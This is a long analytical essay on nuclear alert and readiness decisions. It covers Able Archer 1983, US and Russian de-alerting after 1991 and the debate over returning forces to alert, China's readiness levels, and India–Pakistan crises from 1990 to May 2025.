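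It was therefore lucky that Perroots lacked full knowledge of the Soviet weapons, because it might have persuaded him to recommend an alert. Knowing about RYAN and Soviet fears would have given him a better reason to wait, but Washington did not receive Gordievsky's full account until 1985. The Board called the decision to wait "fortuitous, if ill-informed". CIA officials who reviewed the memorandum agreed that Perroots had been right for the wrong reasons and accepted his concern that another officer in his position might recommend an alert that could have "serious escalatory consequences".

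The praise also depends on the outcome. If the Soviet pilots had been about to attack, their armed aircraft would have faced American squadrons that were only rehearsing. Restraint carried little risk because the Soviet measures were limited and no other Soviet strategic forces appeared to have joined them. The case is weaker evidence for how an officer should act when submarines and missile units are moving too.

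### How frightened was Moscow?

Maloney (2016) sets out the two main readings of Able Archer, either as a crisis on a par with the Cuban missile crisis or as an episode in the long propaganda contest over NATO's new missiles.

The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to preempt or counter a strike launched under cover of the exercise. It based these judgments on the overall pattern of secret speeches, shortened launch times and unusual military activity. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by Fischer, ends with a chapter titled "The War Scare Was for Real". The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* also presents 1983 as a moment of extreme danger. A Soviet General Staff article of February 1984, published by the National Security Archive, complained that NATO's exercises were difficult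 to tell from real preparations for a large attack.

American intelligence analysts had reached the opposite conclusion in their estimates of May and August 1984, judging that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. They argued that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had expected an attack. The Board noticed that the analysts never said which precautions they would have expected from a frightened Soviet Union, which left a gap in their argument.

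Better evidence for the skeptics comes from what Soviet leaders said in private. In 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo in May 1983 that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. According to an East German record dated 7 November 1983, the day the Board says Able Archer began, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief discussed RYAN only briefly and said that there had been no central decisions. Gordievsky did not know about the November military alert, and he suspected that the whole campaign might be an internal political ploy. Fischer later moderated his view and wrote that the Soviets were "nervous but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

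The most likely reading lies between these positions. Soviet commanders took a real and dangerous precaution, but they could have armed some aircraft during the exercise because they thought war was possible and the aircraft were vulnerable, without believing war was likely. There is much less evidence that the Politburo expected an attack that week. The State Department's historians also left the question open.

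The Board's most useful criticism of the 1984 estimates was that analysts should have weighted each plausible explanation both for its probability and for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts saw only a one in five chance that Soviet fear was genuine, but judged that wrongly dismissing it would do ten times as much harm as wrongly believing it. The expected harm from dismissing it would then be two and a half times the expected harm from believing it, so Washington should have been more careful with its exercises even if it thought the fear was probably an act.

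### The records removed in 2025

Perroots's memorandum became public in February 2021, when the State Department included it in a volume of its official documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022. When it came back in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it was missing the 15 pages that had contained the memorandum, the CIA's reply and the historians' discussion of the dispute. A brief notation recorded the cut but gave no reason, as Jones reported that November in the Washington Post article *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*.

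The department told Jones that it made the deletions because of a lawsuit over his own request for the original memorandum. A federal judge had ruled that the CIA did not have to release the memorandum because the agency "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure", and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. According to the National Security Archive, which brought the case, the appeals court did not address withdrawing pages already in print, and some of the deleted material had no part in the lawsuit. The department said that it "was not required to provide public notice". A comparison of the other volumes on its website with archived copies found no similar deletions.

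The Archive republished the missing pages on 14 November 2025. The official volume still contains a shorter note with the British report on how the 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones.

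## Lower readiness after 1991 and the argument over returning to alert

On 27 September 1991, about five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that American bombers would come off alert. Crews unloaded the aircraft and returned the weapons to storage, ending the ground alert that SAC had begun in 1957. Bush also took off alert 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States already planned to scrap under an arms control treaty. He took both steps without waiting for negotiations. On 5 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied by taking about 500 missiles off alert and promising to keep bomber weapons in storage. The bomber promise probably required little change, since Soviet bombers had not stood runway alert a decade earlier.

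The newer American missiles, on land and at sea, stayed on alert. Crews can still fire the land-based ones within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. General Davis, who heads Air Force Global Strike Command, told the Senate in 2026 that the Minuteman III had been on alert for 55 years. Bush had stood down the bombers, which a president could recall after takeoff, but left most of the missiles, which he could not recall, on alert.

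### How ready the forces are in 2026

The most detailed public figures come from the Nuclear Notebook, a series that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists publish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that some 3,912 warheads worldwide are on missiles or at bomber bases. About 2,100 of these, belonging to the United States, Russia, Britain and France, are on high alert.

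The table adds up their estimates for three countries. The day-to-day figure for Russia is especially rough because it is what remains of the 2,100 after subtracting the American warheads and those on one British and one French submarine.

| Country | Warheads ready day to day | Warheads ready once generated |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 760–850 | about 1,670 |
| Russia | 1,100–1,200 | about 1,800 |
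| China | few, if any | at most about 620 |

The generated figures leave out extra warheads that the United States and Russia could add to their missiles. They also leave out shorter-range weapons, such as the roughly 100 American bombs in Europe and nearly 1,800 Russian warheads, most or all of them in storage.

The American total includes 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Eight to ten of the 14 missile submarines are usually at sea, with about 90 warheads each. Four or five of them are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and the others could reach full alert in hours or days. About 60 bombers have nuclear missions, but they normally carry no nuclear weapons. Around 300 of their weapons are at bomber bases, and 505 are in a central depot in New Mexico.

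Generating this force would roughly double the number of ready weapons, as generating SAC's force did in October 1962. But SAC had 653 bombers ready before that crisis began, and the Air Force now keeps no bombers ready.

Russia also keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes and its bombers unarmed, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 198 of the 324 nuclear-armed land-based missiles on mobile launchers. In December 2024 President Putin called for keeping shorter-range nuclear forces "on constant alert", but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that crews are fitting warheads to those weapons in normal times.

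Russian bomber movements have become harder for warning analysts to interpret. Ukrainian drones attacked five air bases in June 2025 and destroyed seven Tu-95s, and Russia has since moved its bombers around and scattered its Tu-160s among several airfields. Bomber dispersal is a standard sign of nuclear preparation, but Russia now has an obvious conventional reason to disperse its bombers and may have one for years.

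### China's move toward readier forces

China has long relied on low daily readiness. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. The government calls this a "moderate" level of alert. In a report to an arms control conference in April 2026, it said that the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would raise the level if the country came under nuclear threat. According to the report, raising the level would itself deter an attack, so Beijing expects an adversary to notice the change.

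Outside analysts describe six stages. Above day-to-day readiness come three classes of preparation:

- At Class 3, missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security.
- At Class 2, they go to maximum readiness.
- At Class 1, designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives.

A preparatory order then sets the timing, and the formal order authorizes the launch. At some point in this sequence, crews have to bring warheads by road or rail and fit them to the missiles.

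China is now building forces that could respond much faster. It has dug about 350 new silos and, according to the Pentagon, has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. It probably also has five early-warning satellites. The Pentagon believes Beijing wants an "early warning counterstrike", a launch after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of an evacuation. The published account did not say whether the unit had a nuclear role.

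This evidence does not prove that China keeps warheads on its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread silo loading in commercial satellite images, although they can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also doubt that President Xi Jinping, who has purged the leaders of his missile force, would give it warheads in normal times. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes the worst-case American predictions as possible but not necessarily the most likely. Still, even without a permanent alert, the new silos could shorten the time China needs to make its force ready to fire, because a missile already in its silo needs less work than one in a depot.

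### After New START

Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Moscow said it would keep to the main limits as long as Washington did. The State Department rejected the offer, and the official responsible called the treaty a "bad deal".

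The expiry removed the legal limit on how large a generated force could become, though it did not put any weapon on alert. Both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now. Adding those warheads, called uploading, is mostly slower than generation. Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days, but a full upload would take months for its submarines and perhaps several years for its land-based missiles. A full upload could increase Russia's deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. The United States could also upload several hundred warheads from its reserve, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

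American commanders say they are ready to load more warheads on Minuteman III missiles and to make all 76 B-52s nuclear-capable again, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Thirty B-52s can now carry only conventional weapons, and small fins on the fuselage let observers tell conventional-only B-52s from nuclear-capable ones. If the Air Force converts all of them, Russian or Chinese analysts will no longer be able to dismiss some B-52 movements as conventional.

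The treaty had also helped each country learn what was normal for the other. By the time Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications. Without new data of this kind, analysts have a less reliable picture of routine activity to compare with an unusual movement in a crisis.

### The case for lowering readiness further

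In 1997 Blair and two Princeton colleagues, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, argued in *Scientific American* that the United States and Russia should take their missiles off alert too. They took Bush's 1991 action as a model. Technicians could, for example, pin open a safety switch in each silo so that the missile could not ignite, or put some warheads in storage. American submarines at sea would still carry hundreds of warheads that a first strike could not reach.

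If missiles can be launched within minutes, a leader can fire them before incoming warheads destroy them, but is also under pressure to decide from sensor reports that may be false. If Russian missiles had needed a day's work before launch during the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, even a badly mistaken judgment that morning could not have started a war, because everyone would have known the alarm was false long before crews had the missiles ready.

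In 2015 a Global Zero commission under General James Cartwright, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, proposed a gradual version. Russia and the United States would take a fifth of their high-alert weapons off alert within a year and all of them within ten, so that each weapon would need one to three days to launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, has concentrated on American silo missiles, which its analysts consider most likely to tempt a president to launch on a false warning. Using the safety switches to take these missiles off alert would need no new equipment, because maintenance crews already use them for protection while working on the missiles.

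The amount of danger these measures would remove is hard to estimate. No country has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false warning, and several safeguards stand between an alarm and a launch. Supporters base their argument on how bad a single failure would be.

### The race back to alert

Critics reply that in a serious crisis both governments would want their weapons ready again, and whichever finished first might gain an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in 1962, warning that a war between fully disarmed countries could begin as a race to rearm. The Obama administration considered lower alert rates for its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review but rejected them, partly because it concluded that an adversary might have an incentive to attack before American forces had finished returning to alert.

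A hypothetical example shows when such a lead would matter. Countries A and B each have 1,500 warheads, of which 500 would survive a surprise attack at day-to-day readiness and 1,100 would survive one after generation. Generation takes three days at a steady pace, and A starts one day before B.

| Days since A started | A's survivable warheads | B's survivable warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
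| 1 | 700 | 500 |
| 2 | 900 | 700 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

If B's leaders believe that 300 surviving warheads are enough to deter A, A's lead doesn't matter, because B has 500 from the start and can wait for better evidence before it generates any forces. If B's war plan requires 800, perhaps to cover hundreds of military targets, B falls short until two and a half days after A started, a full day after A reaches 800. B then has a strong reason to hurry, and a reason to start first next time. If the plan requires 1,200, neither side can meet it even when fully generated. The lead therefore matters only if the requirement is above 500 and no higher than 1,100.

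A might also attack early to reduce the number of warheads B can retaliate with. 500 warheads survive to hit A if it strikes before B has generated its forces, compared with 1,100 if it strikes after B has finished. But by waiting, A may avoid war. If harm rises in proportion to the number of warheads, an early strike reduces A's expected losses only when A thinks war is more than 45 percent likely anyway (500 divided by 1,100). If the first 500 warheads would do 90 percent of the harm that 1,100 would, that threshold rises to 90 percent. The second assumption is more realistic for attacks on cities, because the largest cities would be among the first targets.

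The result changes if a de-alerting agreement leaves each side only 50 warheads that would survive a surprise attack. If harm is proportional to the number of warheads, A's threshold falls below 5 percent, and B can no longer assume that it has time to wait. The critics are right about such an agreement, but their argument is much weaker against a plan that stands down silo missiles and leaves the 500 warheads alone.

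### Submarines, staggered steps and verification

Most supporters of lower readiness rely on submarines to provide those 500. The four or five American boats on hard alert carry about 360 to 450 warheads, and the other boats at sea carry about the same number. An attack on the silos would not destroy any of these, so Washington would have little need to rush its land-based missiles back to alert.

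Russia has more of its deployed missile warheads on land than at sea (892 against 704), and it has usually kept a smaller share of its submarines on patrol than the United States has. Its planners therefore rely more on getting mobile launchers out of their garrisons and launching silo missiles in time. Russia would give up more under an agreement that treated both countries' silos alike, unless it first kept more launchers in the field or more submarines at sea. These deployments would cost money, and American analysts would have to get used to seeing more Russian launchers on the roads.

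Standing down in stages answers part of the objection. If the two sides stand down a fifth of their weapons at a time, a side that secretly restores that fifth gains only a small lead. They can also choose measures that take similar times to reverse. These times depend on people as well as hardware. If the United States had 40 crews that could each restore three missiles a day, it would need more than three days to restore 400. With 80 crews, it would need less than two. An agreement that counted only missiles would therefore not prevent a side from gaining a lead by adding crews.

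Inspectors could check silo switches or seal stored warheads, and the other side would know from a broken seal that re-alerting had begun. This would make a secret head start less likely, but it would also mean that even the first precaution immediately alarmed the other side. Submarines are harder to verify because a navy cannot prove what its crews are doing at sea without revealing where the submarines are. With New START gone, any new agreement would also require the two countries to rebuild inspections they had spent decades developing.

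The two sides in this debate emphasize different risks, a mistaken launch and a race to re-alert missiles in a crisis. Suppose that standing down the missiles removed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch, and that a crisis serious enough to start a race came once in 20 years. If war from either cause would be equally bad, lower readiness would be safer overall as long as the race added less than two percentage points to the chance of war in each such crisis. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Given the evidence about submarines, standing down American silo missiles would probably add very little to the danger of a race. The case for Russia doing the same is weaker until it has a larger force that can survive an attack without launching quickly.

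### A larger and more visible decision

Lower daily readiness makes a false alarm less dangerous but makes the decision to generate forces more important. If a force needs three days to become ready instead of three hours, leaders who want it ready by a given date must give the order almost three days sooner, on weaker strategic warning. They may also hesitate longer, because the order would break so sharply with normal practice. China is the extreme case, since a full generation would take it from perhaps no armed missiles to several hundred warheads on launchers.

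Returning bombers to alert would be easier for an adversary to see today than adding to the alert force was in 1973. SAC already had armed aircraft standing on the ramps then, so an observer had to notice that their number had grown. American bombers have not routinely carried live nuclear weapons for more than thirty years, so loading even one would stand out. Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana currently has no nuclear storage, so the Air Force would have to bring in weapons for the B-52s there or send the aircraft elsewhere to collect them.

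Because generation is so rare, warning analysts are less likely to mistake ordinary activity for it and would take a real case more seriously. The main source of confusion is training. Kristensen and colleagues describe an exercise each April in which B-52 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota practice nuclear generation, and a larger one toward the end of the year. Bombers have also rehearsed scattering to small airfields since 2019. These exercises help crews keep skills they no longer use every day, but look much like preparations for war.

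### Should American bombers return to alert?

The Air Force has reconsidered the 1991 decision more than once. In October 2017 the press reported that it was preparing to put B-52s back on round-the-clock alert. The War Zone's *No, the USAF Hasn’t Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back On 24/7 Alert* explained that it had not done so. When a reporter asked General David Goldfein, the Air Force chief of staff, whether such an alert would deter anyone, he said it depended partly on "whether they’re paying attention to our readiness status". It had been similarly uncertain whether the Soviet Union would notice Nixon's secret alert in 1969.

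In October 2023 a bipartisan commission on the country's strategic posture went further and recommended planning to keep part of the future bomber fleet on continuous alert by the time the new B-21 was fully in service. Supporters worry that a surprise attack could destroy nearly all the bombers because they sit at only three main bases. They also worry that, as China's arsenal grows, the United States may have to deter two large nuclear powers at once. The United States can also use bombers to send a message in a way it cannot with submarines on patrol. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, which called bombers the "most flexible and visible leg" of the American force.

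Returning bombers to alert would bring a modest benefit with the present fleet. Ten fully loaded B-52s could carry 200 nuclear cruise missiles, about half as many warheads as the submarines on hard alert carry. But treaty data from September 2022 listed only 33 deployed nuclear B-52s, so ten would be almost a third of them. The Air Force also wants these aircraft for conventional missions, and the design has been in service for 64 years. Keeping nuclear weapons aboard them every day would bring back some of the accident risks of the Cold War alerts.

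The 2025 drone attack on Russia's bombers showed how easily parked aircraft can be destroyed, but a return to ground alert might not protect bombers from a similar attack. A bomber on ground alert escapes only if its crew receives enough warning to take off. Crews might get no warning of drones launched from a truck a few miles away, and their aircraft would then be on the ramp with fuel and nuclear weapons aboard. Shelters, better base defenses and unpredictable dispersal would help more.

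The stronger argument for alert concerns a missile attack in the middle of a crisis, when the bombers would have several minutes to escape. A president could meet that danger by putting some of them on alert once the crisis began, but only by acting on strategic warning in time. As of early 2026, American bombers still carried no nuclear weapons in normal times. But the Air Force is adding storage that will raise the number of bomber bases able to hold nuclear weapons from two to five by the 2030s. Crews at the additional bases will then be able to load their aircraft without waiting for a convoy or transport plane that an adversary might notice.

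## India and Pakistan: readiness moves under short warning, 1990 to 2026

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Outside analysts have generally assumed that in peacetime both countries store their warheads separately from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, much as China has done with most of its warheads. If so, an alert in either country would begin with convoys moving the warheads and technicians fitting them, and would probably take hours or days.

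A ballistic missile could travel the roughly 700 kilometers between New Delhi and Islamabad in about seven minutes. Neither country appears to have satellites that can detect a missile launch, and each sees less of the other's bases than the Americans and Soviets saw of each other's. Both therefore depend heavily on strategic warning, some of which has come from the United States.

Many Indian and Pakistani weapons can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes yearly estimates of nuclear forces, warns that a country under attack may be unable to tell which kind is coming, according to The New Indian Express' *India may be mating nuclear warheads with launchers in peacetime*. Aircraft raise the same problem. FAS's *Photo Depicts Potential Nuclear Mission for Pakistan's JF-17 Aircraft* examines a 2023 photograph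 of a JF-17, an ordinary Pakistani fighter, reportedly carrying a type of cruise missile that Pakistan associates with nuclear use. If crews ready a squadron of these fighters, an observer cannot easily tell whether the mission is nuclear or conventional.

### Storage, canisters and submarine patrols

In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026), Moeed Yusuf, who was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and Rizwan Zeb call India and Pakistan's traditional arrangement "recessed deterrence". They explain that each country would have to take several preparatory steps before it could credibly threaten to use a nuclear weapon. As in China, crews would have to move the warheads and fit them to launchers, and satellites or agents might notice some of this work.

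India is now shortening the sequence. It has begun to keep missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that protect a missile in storage and also serve as its launch tube. Opening a canister in a crisis to install a warhead would be awkward, so analysts suspect that India may eventually seal some missiles with their warheads already fitted. A crew could then drive out, raise the tube and fire. Observers would no longer be able to watch for the warhead convoy or the fitting of the warhead, the two steps they would most want to see. However, a canister on a truck does not prove that the missile inside has a warhead.

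Submarines remove the same steps more completely. A crew at sea cannot collect warheads from a depot, so a submarine must sail with armed missiles to deter anyone while on patrol. SIPRI estimates in its 2026 yearbook that India may have put 12 warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. In earlier years it counted no deployed Indian warheads. Business Today's *Major strategic shift* reports that SIPRI counts the other 178 as stored.

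The estimate is inferred from missile canisters and submarine patrols, and SIPRI attaches "considerable uncertainty" to it. India's first missile submarine can carry twelve short-range missiles, so the figure of twelve probably reflects one boat's capacity rather than an observed count of warheads. It is clearer that India's capacity at sea is growing, since its newest submarine has twice as many missile tubes as the first two and a fourth boat should enter service in 2027. Pakistan's sea-based weapons are still in development.

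When all Indian warheads were in storage, a day without convoys gave Pakistani analysts some evidence that India was not getting ready, but it is no evidence about a submarine that sailed weeks earlier with its warheads aboard. However, a routine patrol does not produce a sudden burst of activity that someone could misread in a crisis.

### Hersh's 1990 and Riedel's 1999

The first alleged readiness move came before either country had declared itself a nuclear power. In the spring of 1990, during an uprising in Indian-held Kashmir, Indian and Pakistani forces along the border were tense. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* in 1993 that Pakistan had assembled nuclear weapons, moved them by truck toward an air base and readied F-16s to carry them. President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals in May 1990.

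The Gates mission is well documented, but the evidence for the trucks and armed F-16s is weak. Robert Oakley and William Clark, the American ambassadors in Islamabad and New Delhi during the crisis, disputed Hersh's account at a Stimson Center meeting in 1994. The political scientist Devin Hagerty reviewed the evidence a year later and found little support for the account. Hersh relied heavily on intelligence officials, who may have seen reports that the ambassadors did not, but nobody has released any such reports.

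The evidence for 1999 is better. Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the Indian town of Kargil. As the fighting turned against Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif flew to Washington to meet President Clinton on 4 July. Bruce Riedel, the White House aide who took notes, wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. According to Riedel, Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew how far his own army had gone with these preparations. Riedel wrote that Sharif seemed taken aback and said only that India was probably doing the same.

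Pakistani officials denied it. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief in 1999 and later president, wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan could not have deployed a nuclear weapon because its capability was not yet operational. He had planned the Kargil operation, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. But the two accounts could both be true, because American satellites could have seen missile units moving without warheads. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reported that India had brought some of its own weapons close to readiness.

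Riedel is a named witness to the conversation, but he was passing on the intelligence secondhand, and the underlying reports are still secret. Some Pakistani missile activity is therefore likely, but it is unproven that Pakistan prepared warheads. If Sharif's surprise was genuine, it is worrying, because a prime minister who does not know that his army has raised its readiness cannot explain the move to anyone or order it reversed.

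### The mobilization of 2001 and 2002

Gunmen attacked India's parliament on 13 December 2001. India blamed Pakistan and militant groups based there, and mobilized nearly 800,000 troops. Pakistan also mobilized, and finished first because its peacetime bases are closer to the border. India planned a commando operation across the Line of Control in January 2002 but called it off. Tension rose again in May after an attack on a bus and an Indian army camp killed 31 people. The armies did not begin to stand down until October.

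The evidence of conventional readiness here is overwhelming, but there is very little evidence of nuclear readiness. Yusuf and Zeb mention talk of unusual movement around Pakistan's nuclear sites in May, and reports, which they describe as unconfirmed, that missiles had moved. Pakistan did test three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days late that month. The tests were good signals, but firing a test missile does not make any other missile readier.

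Both governments also sent calming signals. On 1 January 2002, with their armies facing each other, they exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities and their locations, as they do every year under an agreement not to attack those sites. Later that month General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use a nuclear weapon if, among other conditions, it lost a large part of its territory or a large part of its army or air force. Yusuf and Zeb read this as reassurance, since the conditions were extreme. An Indian planner could also have read it as a guide to how far India could go without provoking a nuclear response.

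### Missile threats in February 2019

In a night raid on 26 February 2019, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan. The raid followed a suicide bombing that killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Pakistani leaders believed the type of aircraft India used could also carry nuclear weapons, and they might have taken the raid for the start of a larger attack. They waited for daylight to see what had been hit. On 27 February Pakistan's air force struck back, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot.

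The same day, Pakistan's prime minister met the National Command Authority (NCA), the civilian and military body that oversees nuclear weapons. "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means," the military spokesman told reporters. This was clearly a nuclear hint, but the meeting alone does not show that any warheads were moved.

The missile threats that followed were probably conventional. Indian media reported that India had readied missiles against six targets. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner in Islamabad, said Pakistan had credible information about nine missiles and that India would escalate if it did not get the pilot back. India publicly denied deploying any. According to Yusuf and Zeb, Pakistani leaders took the threat seriously but did not believe India was about to put nuclear warheads on the missiles. Yusuf joined the government only after the crisis, but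 his account agrees with Bisaria's on the main point.

Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state during the 2019 crisis, gave a more frightening account in his 2023 memoir. He wrote that his Indian counterpart told him Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons, and that American officials needed several hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Nobody has published evidence that Pakistan was preparing its weapons, so Pompeo's account is better evidence that Indian leaders feared a nuclear alert than that one took place. India's navy announced in March 2019 that it had sent nuclear submarines to sea during the crisis, but did not disclose how they were armed.

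### Four days in May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir on 22 April 2025. Fifteen days later India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir that it linked to terrorism. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night, and both sides then attacked with drones for two nights. The times below come from the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary that carefully separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

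| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9 p.m. | Vice President J. D. Vance warns India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, that dramatic escalation is likely |
| 10 May, about 2:30 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, one of at least 11 sites it attacks that night |
| 7:30 a.m. | Reuters reports, citing the military, that the prime minister has called a meeting of the NCA |
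| about 8 a.m. | Washington announces that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief |
| 10:30 a.m. | The defense minister, Khawaja Asif, says that no NCA meeting is scheduled |
| 3 p.m. | Indian and Pakistani officers agree to a ceasefire by telephone |

The announcement of the NCA meeting was the most open nuclear signal of the conflict. Debak Das, a nuclear security scholar quoted in The Telegraph India's *Pakistan defence minister denies report of nuclear command authority meeting*, called it a reminder that Pakistan had nuclear weapons and possibly an appeal for outside mediation.

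Accounts of the meeting differ. Asif denied that anyone had scheduled it, while Yusuf and Zeb write that the prime minister called it and then canceled it. A commentary published more than a year later, Indian Defense News' *India And China's Nuclear Readiness Shift Raises Risks Across Southern Asia* (2026), states that the NCA met. Yusuf and Zeb's version fits the timing best, because Pakistan was by then working on a ceasefire through Rubio.

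CNN reported that "alarming intelligence" had prompted Vance's call, but officials did not reveal what the intelligence was. It cannot have concerned the NCA announcement or the strike on Nur Khan, because Vance called more than five hours before the strike. American analysts may have seen Pakistan preparing to fire conventional ballistic missiles, which it did that night. According to the Stimson Center account, such preparations alone probably would not have changed American policy so abruptly, and changes in Pakistan's nuclear stockpile had drawn Washington into earlier crises. If such changes also prompted Vance's call, Pakistan raised its nuclear readiness before announcing an NCA meeting that it did not hold. There is no public proof that Pakistan raised its readiness.

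India's targets added to the confusion. Nur Khan is just over a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. Clary told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. SIPRI believes that India hit air and missile bases that have nuclear missions. There is almost no evidence for a rumor that India also struck a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and at least one video that people shared as proof came from another conflict. India's government told members of parliament that it had attacked no nuclear facilities, according to Onmanorama (2025).

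Some of the missiles aimed at Nur Khan were BrahMos cruise missiles. India describes the BrahMos as conventional, but Pakistani analysts often treat it as dual-capable. *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani research center CISS, argues that in a high-intensity conflict the target country would have to assume the worst. India had accidentally launched a BrahMos into Pakistan in March 2022, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

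Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Pakistan's prime minister, said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile coming toward Nur Khan was nuclear, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025). A BrahMos flies nearly a kilometer a second, so he was describing about the last 30 to 45 kilometers of its flight. Radar crews may have detected it that late, or he may have been dramatizing. Either way, the military did not have to decide before the missile landed, because one missile could not have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal and the explosion would have shown whether the warhead was nuclear. The time pressure would be much worse if dozens of missiles were heading for command posts and storage sites at once.

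Pakistan also chose not to use its Babur cruise missiles against Indian air bases, according to War on the Rocks' *Pakistan’s New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited*, because the Strategic Plans Division keeps all of them and other governments would have taken any move to ready them as preparation for nuclear use. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional missiles. This could let it ready such missiles without involving the nuclear force, but the separation will only help if Indian analysts can tell the two forces apart.

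India's foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that there had been no Pakistani nuclear signaling, according to unnamed sources in The Week's *India-Pakistan conflict was always in conventional domain Misri to Par panel* (2025). Yusuf and Zeb, writing from the Pakistani side, also found none "of note". Both sides have reasons to say this, since India wants to show that it can strike without facing nuclear threats and Pakistan wants to look responsible. But the public record mostly supports them, apart from three hours on the morning of 10 May. President Trump's claim that he stopped a nuclear war goes well beyond the published evidence.

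### What Washington told each side

In these crises, India and Pakistan have each relied on American officials to tell them what the other was doing, which gave them some of the information their own warning analysts could not. The two governments have seldom talked directly at critical moments. The hotline between their military headquarters was not working in 2001 and 2002, and in 2019 Modi's government declined a call from Pakistan's prime minister.

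US diplomacy has sometimes calmed India and Pakistan. In December 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell assured Pakistan that India would not attack. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, Pakistan's president, Asif Zardari, took a call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened imminent war. The caller was an al-Qaeda prisoner in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military took extra measures to prepare for an Indian attack. The confusion lasted for hours, until Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who could reach both governments, established that the call was a hoax.

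American messages have also increased alarm in Pakistan. Senator John McCain visited the region after the Mumbai attacks and gave Pakistani leaders the impression that India might strike and that Washington could not stop it. Pakistan replied through the American military that it would retaliate at once. In 2019, by one account, an American warning about India's missiles helped convince Pakistan that the threat was serious. Even an accurate warning can give the side that receives it a reason to get ready faster.

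Another problem is that governments know Washington is watching. According to the Stimson Center account, there is evidence that Pakistan meant some past changes to its stockpile mainly for the United States to see. A government that wants mediation has a reason to make its forces look more alarming than they are. American analysts may then correctly detect a movement but misjudge its purpose. If they share that reading with India, India receives a warning of attack, although Pakistan moved its forces to bring in a mediator.

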